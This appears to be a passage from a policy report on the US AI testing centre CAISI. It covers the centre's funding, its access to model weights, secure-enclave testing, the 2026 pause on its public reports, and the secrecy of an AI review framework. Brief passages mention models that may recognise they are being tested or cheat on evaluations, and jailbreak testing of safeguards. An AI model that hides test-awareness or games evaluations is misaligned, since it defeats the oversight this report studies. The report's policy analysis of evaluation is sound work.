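Congress could make hiring easier without spending much. The higher pay that the draft Great American AI Act offers experts would help, but it would do little to speed up security clearances, which can take many months. A researcher with other job offers may not wait that long. CAISI could start new staff on unclassified work while they wait, because much of its testing of open-weight models doesn't require classified information.

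### Access to models and their internals

More money can't get CAISI access to an unreleased model if the developer refuses to share it. It also can't fully make up for a late start. Testers can rent computers to run thousands of tasks at once, but they still need time to study the failures, improve the prompts and test again.

Testers may also want access to a model's internals, meaning its weights and the calculations it performs while answering. These could help them tell whether a model recognises that it is being tested, which its written answers may not reveal. NIST's summary of CAISI's agreements with developers does not list access to weights among the things they allow. CAISI can examine both weights and calculations in open-weight models, so it may be able to study the internals of open-weight Chinese models more thoroughly than those of the leading American ones.

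### Borrowed staff, tests and technology

CAISI reduces its costs by using other organizations' work. Besides METR and SecureBio, its research partners include RAND, Scale AI and Carnegie Mellon University, and CAISI can share improved versions of the private benchmarks it borrows. Borrowing a benchmark that cost $2 million to make would save CAISI a fifth of its annual budget. But a borrowed test measures what its makers cared about, and some makers also work for developers, who may have seen the tasks.

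NIST also hosts guest researchers, who often stay on their own employers' payrolls, so it can bring in a specialist cheaply for a few months. Guests are better suited to developing methods than to testing unreleased models, because a university researcher may return to a laboratory funded by a competitor of the model's developer. Accredited outside assessors could spread the costs further, though CAISI would still have to check their work.

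NIST's largest recent partnership is with MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government. The agreement is worth $20 million (BABL AI, *NIST Invests $20 Million With MITRE to Boost AI in Manufacturing*), about twice CAISI's annual appropriation. It pays for two centres, one meant to raise manufacturing productivity and the other to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks (King & Spalding, *NIST Establishes AI Centers to Advance US Manufacturing Productivity*).

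The centres will carry out some technical evaluations of AI safety and security, but their main purpose is to get companies to use AI tools. NIST says the agreement builds on CAISI's partnerships. It lets NIST use MITRE's engineers without hiring them as federal employees. But it can only partly substitute for a bigger CAISI, because a team that helps factories adopt AI agents will learn little about whether an unreleased model can design a pathogen.

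CAISI's agreement with OpenMined deals with access rather than staff. A developer doesn't want to hand over its weights, and a tester doesn't want to hand over secret questions. One possible solution is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read:

1. The developer and the tester each encrypt their material and send it to the enclave.
2. The enclave's hardware proves to both of them which program it is running.
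3. The program runs the test inside the enclave.
4. It releases only the results that both sides agreed to share.

This would help keep the tests secret, which lowers their cost per model. But if only a total score is released, nobody can read the transcripts to see whether the model cheated or the scoring script failed. The developer and tester would have to agree to share at least a sample of transcripts, and the developer might object that these reveal too much about its model.

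### Whether money or authority limits the work more

More money would probably buy better tests. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at the simulated network, which left a range of about 2% to 40% for its true success rate. Ten successes in 100 attempts would have narrowed the range to 6–17%. At $200 an attempt, the extra 90 attempts would have cost $18,000. An institute that can't spend such sums will publish much less precise results than it could.

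Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and 25 other organisations wrote to House appropriators in April asking for more funding for NIST and CAISI, but didn't suggest an amount. The signatories include software companies and Carnegie Mellon, which works with CAISI. ABC News reported that OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A developer that asks for better-funded testers probably doesn't expect them to be a serious obstacle, but it might also prefer one competent federal tester to many state regulators.

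Spending records give some support to the view that money has not been the main limit. In fiscal 2025, NIST had $51 million for AI but committed only $38.2 million, or 75%, compared with 98% across its laboratory programmes as a whole. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, so they don't show that CAISI had money to spare. A change of administration may also have delayed contracts and hiring. NIST expected to catch up in 2026 by committing $70 million, more than that year's appropriation.

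The dispute over Anthropic's models is stronger evidence that authority matters. If officials paid little attention to CAISI's tests, as seems likely, they would have paid no more attention to a test with ten times as many tasks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the $20 million bill would let CAISI do what it already does "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

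UK AISI complicates this argument because it seems to have more influence than CAISI, even though it has no regulatory powers. Its budget may be part of the reason, since a well-funded institute can earn attention by finding faults nobody else has found. Its close links to the rest of the government may also help.

Money seems to limit the quality of CAISI's tests more than access and authority do, while access and authority matter more for whether it can test a model in time and whether anyone acts on the result. An increase to $20–30 million looks easy to justify, since the president's request would add less than 2% of NIST's laboratory budget. Spending $100 million well would be harder. The extra $89 million would pay for about 190 posts at the request's average of about $470,000 per new post, including contracts and equipment, while NIST's entire AI programme grew by 12 posts in 2026.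 CAISI could spend more of the money on computing and outside experts instead, but it would still need enough of its own staff to judge whether the contractors' tests were any good.

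## Who can check the results, and who can suppress them

An institute with good methods and enough money can still mislead the public if somebody else decides which results are published. A developer wants good results for its models, and it can stop giving the tester access to them or, if it pays the tester, hire a different one. Politicians may want results that suit their policies, and they can replace the head of a government institute or tell it to stop publishing. A tester therefore needs independence from both. CAISI takes no fees from developers, but the Commerce Department chooses its director. A private auditor doesn't answer to a minister, but it depends on clients for its income.

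Testers can also lose their independence from developers and from politicians at the same time, because a developer that can't influence the testers directly can lobby the politicians who oversee them. The Brennan Center listed "susceptibility to outside interests" among the reasons to distrust the administration's oversight of AI.

Openness helps outsiders notice interference, though it doesn't prevent it. Suppose an institute tests four American and four Chinese models and finds serious faults in two of each. If its superiors let it publish only the reports on the Chinese models, readers will learn of two faulty Chinese models and no faulty American ones, even though every published figure is correct. They could spot the gap if the institute had also published a list of all eight tests.

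### April to June 2026

Collin Burns started work as CAISI's director on Monday 20 April 2026, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report based on anonymous sources and relayed in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials were reportedly concerned that Burns had worked at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the Commerce Department's milder account, in which Burns was still going through onboarding when the department chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

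A recent employee of a developer can have a conflict of interest, so excluding Burns might have made CAISI more independent of the companies. But an official in that position would usually sell any shares and stay out of decisions about the former employer. Both press accounts point to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic as the reason, and neither mentions doubts about Burns's competence.

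Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, although in April the department had described Fall simply as the next director. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting director.

Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that NIST's announcement of CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had disappeared from the web by the afternoon of 11 May, six days after NIST posted it. The link led first to an error message and later to CAISI's own site. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* noted that the testing might well be continuing, and it apparently was.

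The page posed no obvious danger. A surviving copy of NIST's text names the companies, describes the agreements in general terms and gives the number of evaluations CAISI had completed. Its most sensitive detail is probably that the agreements support testing in classified environments. In early December, NIST's list of CAISI news still had no entry for these agreements, though it included those with GSA and OpenMined.

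The most direct interference came to light on 9 June, when the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out EO 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. The instruction came amid concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would continue to test models internally and work with other agencies.

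Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. According to Lawfare, while the administration was still arguing over how to vet new models, he had proposed that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence house a centre for evaluating them. The security concern may have been sincere, but an official who has proposed a rival to CAISI is a poor choice to decide what CAISI may publish.

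### What CAISI published afterwards

CAISI published its next evaluation, of GLM-5.2, on 17 July, a little over five weeks after the Journal's story. It had finished the work on 8 July (CAISI, 2026), so its staff evidently kept testing during the pause. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed on 23 July and the assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. NIST has since also published guidance on uplift studies and on responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of models. Neither NIST nor the White House seems to have announced the end of the pause.

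All three evaluations were of Chinese models, as were those in the year before the pause, such as CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking. The last reports that NIST devoted to American models were on its joint tests with the United Kingdom in late 2024. CAISI's confidentiality terms with American developers and the AI Action Plan's focus on Chinese models are more likely reasons why American models are missing. The June instruction can't be the main reason, because they were already missing before it, and neither can CAISI's remit, which NIST says covers both countries' systems.

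American models do appear in these reports for comparison. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report gives Mythos Preview's scores on two hacking benchmarks, tested with some of the model's safeguards switched off. Presumably with permission, CAISI published a measure of the same ability that had reportedly worried officials in June. Six days later, the UK AISI / CAISI assessment gave results for the "most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them in its text.

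The pause left no obvious gap in the public record. The reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 came out eleven weeks apart, a shorter gap than the one of about five months between the reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and V4 Pro. Outsiders know about the instruction only because somebody told a newspaper, and they can't tell whether it delayed a report, cancelled one or made no difference.

### Budd, Khanna and the charge of censorship

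Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June, asking only that the White House let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's public reports had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI.

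Both evaluations that Budd cited were of DeepSeek's models, and CAISI's publications since July fit the request well. But they are of little use to a hospital or bank that wants an official test of an American product.

Representative Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick on 13 August. His letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026) asked the department to justify the departures of Burns and Fall, the deleted page and the block on reports. It also asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship.

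Khanna's letter is partly overstated. Khanna says Fall was ousted, but according to the press reports Fall resigned. Khanna also complains of blocked reports, yet cites the Kimi K3 assessment that CAISI had published three weeks earlier. The point about propaganda is stronger, because the AI Action Plan specifically called for that research. But CAISI had already left the subject out of its V4 Pro report on 1 May, so the June instruction doesn't explain that omission. CAISI may have received a separate instruction, or it may have put its few staff on hacking tests instead.

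Critics outside Congress were more concerned about secrecy in general. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objected that NIST and CAISI are civilian bodies whose public-facing work "is now being censored". "Censored" is a strong word for a government telling one of its own offices to pause some reports, and CAISI resumed publishing a month later. Still, officials stopped a measurement body from reporting its results and gave no public explanation.

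Hickok accepts one reason for classifying the benchmark, that secrecy keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Her main complaint is that nobody outside the executive branch has to check the benchmark. EO 14409 requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). With drugs and cars, by contrast, the government publishes at least some of its criteria or leaves records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. Hickok also doubts that many foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use, which is a problem for an administration that wants to export American AI.

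### Which parts of a report are dangerous

The risk of publishing an evaluation depends on which part of it comes out:

| Part of the report | What an attacker could gain | What could usually come out |
|---|---|---|
| Test items, transcripts and working attacks | Instructions to copy | The number and type of tasks, and harmless examples |
| Methods | Sometimes a better way to prompt a model | Software, settings, time limits and scoring rules |
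| Scores | Knowledge of which model to use | Overall scores, after a delay if a serious flaw remains open |
| Conclusions | Little more than the scores give | Nearly all, in general terms |

CAISI already divides its reports in roughly this way. In one test of GLM-5.2's safeguards, it sent the model 30 malicious requests about hacking. The report describes the kinds of activity they covered, how many public jailbreaks CAISI tried and how it graded the answers, but CAISI keeps the requests themselves private. This lets readers judge whether the test was sensible without giving criminals requests they could use.

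It is harder to decide whether to publish scores. Withholding them protects little when others have published similar ones, as had happened with Mythos Preview. According to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), UK AISI had reported by May that the model solved 73% of its expert-level hacking puzzles and completed a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. Attackers could therefore learn that Mythos was good at hacking without CAISI's figures.

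Secrecy is easier to justify for detailed scores in biology. A terrorist could use them to learn which steps in making a pathogen can be done with a model's help and which still need a human expert. Publishing scores could also reveal the NSA's secret threshold. If people learned that models scoring 55% and 58% had not been designated and one scoring 61% had, they would know roughly where the threshold was.

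A pause on all public reports was therefore broader than the stated risk required. A few weeks' pause might be reasonable if the agencies used it to agree on rules for what CAISI could safely release. But they haven't released any such rules, so nobody outside the agencies knows whether the next report on a dangerous ability will be published.

### The freedom of information lawsuit

The White House has also kept its August framework for testing models secret. Only participating companies would get the details, and EO 14409 doesn't require publication, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups that wanted the text published, and reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

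Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the documents from four federal bodies on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued them on 1 September. It wanted the framework, the names of the participants and the legal basis for the review (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the records would lose their value within weeks because new models were already going through the review.

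The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. In a letter of 30 October, the government said it had found 30 records with a total of 60 pages and would release none of them, even in part. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes what they are:

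- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government offered as its record on legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, identifying the "trusted partners" cleared for early access to a model

The government has a good case for withholding the messages. Hackers could use a list of trusted partners to identify companies that may hold a powerful unreleased model, and the government says it drew the names from confidential customer lists.

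Its case for withholding the whole framework is weaker. Officials had already gone over the framework with several companies, and Axios expected it to cover matters such as intellectual property and nondisclosure as well as security. Some passages may describe how the government protects a model, but it is hard to believe that releasing every sentence of the seven pages would harm national security. The draft order is an odd answer to a question about legal authority, because a draft has no legal force. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims.

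Secret rules also make unfair treatment hard to prove. A small developer that waits 30 days while a larger competitor waits 10 can't tell whether officials followed the framework or favoured the competitor.

### Safeguards against suppression

People who want CAISI to do the testing care most about a statutory mandate, because it would protect the centre from closure. But a law that only established CAISI would not have stopped the June instruction. The law would also have to set a deadline by which the centre must publish its results, and list the permitted reasons for delay. The AI Action Plan asked for evaluations of Chinese models to be published "as appropriate", which lets officials decide each time whether to publish.

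A fixed term for the director would also mainly help a civilian institute, though the protection would be limited. The head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term, but Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer in August 2025, hours after a weak jobs report, when she had more than two years left. A fixed term makes a dismissal more conspicuous and might attract better candidates, but the president can ignore it unless the law also limits the grounds for removal. The Supreme Court has recently been hostile to such limits.

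The same bureau also announces the dates of its reports in advance, which is a more useful protection because everyone would notice if the monthly jobs figures did not appear. CAISI could publish a register of the tests it has finished, adding tests of unreleased models once those models come out, and promise a report on each test within, say, 90 days. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the register. If it had already existed, it would also have shown whether the June instruction held anything back.

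If security agencies lead the tests, the public will never see the full results, so delayed or redacted publication is essential. CAISI's recent reports suggest that clearing a text needn't take long. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment nine days after finishing it, and its Kimi K3 assessment a week after the model's release. Someone other than the agency that ran the test should decide on the redactions, since that agency may want to hide its own mistakes. Courts can do this, but the lawsuit over the framework shows how slow they are compared with the pace of new model releases.

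The security agencies' case depends even more on outside review by people with clearances, such as GAO auditors or staff at the research centres that the Federation of American Scientists wants to use. These reviewers could check a sample of the work instead of repeating all of it. If a scoring script marks correct answers wrong on ten of a benchmark's 100 tasks, a reviewer who checks 20 tasks at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the faulty tasks. The reviewer could then tell Congress how many errors the check found without describing the tasks. Such a review would catch technical mistakes more reliably than political interference, because a reviewer who sees only finished tests won't learn of one that officials cancelled.

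Having a second institute repeat the test is the best check on a wrong score. This check is most needed under proposals to use private assessors, because a developer usually chooses and pays its assessor. The standards body could have another assessor repeat a random fifth of the tests, which would add about 20% to the total cost if a repeat costs as much as the original. No assessor would know in advance which of its results would be checked.

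Having a second institute repeat a test also protects the results from suppression, provided that the two institutes answer to different governments. Officials in Washington could stop CAISI's reports but could not order UK AISI to stop publishing its own. Joint reports offer less protection, since either government can presumably refuse to release one. This protection fails if the second institute can't get the model, which could happen if the secret framework stops American companies from sharing unreleased models abroad.

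### Whether UK AISI publishes more freely

UK AISI's record looks more open than CAISI's. It published a detailed evaluation of Mythos Preview, an American model, while CAISI has not devoted a report to an American model since 2024. But UK AISI's report on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro refers to "internal testing conducted in 2025", so UK AISI also keeps some results to itself for a time.

British ministers may have less reason to suppress UK AISI's reports than the White House had to stop CAISI's, because most of the leading models UK AISI tests come from American or Chinese companies, and a bad result seldom embarrasses a British one. UK AISI's position outside a standards body probably doesn't protect its reports, because it is part of a ministry, and ministers could presumably stop them just as easily.

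CAISI's own history also counts against the idea. It was part of NIST when it published the 2024 results for American models and it still is, but the administration and the terms of its agreements with developers have since changed. NIST's face recognition programme still publicly ranks named companies' products, because it tests only companies that accept publication.
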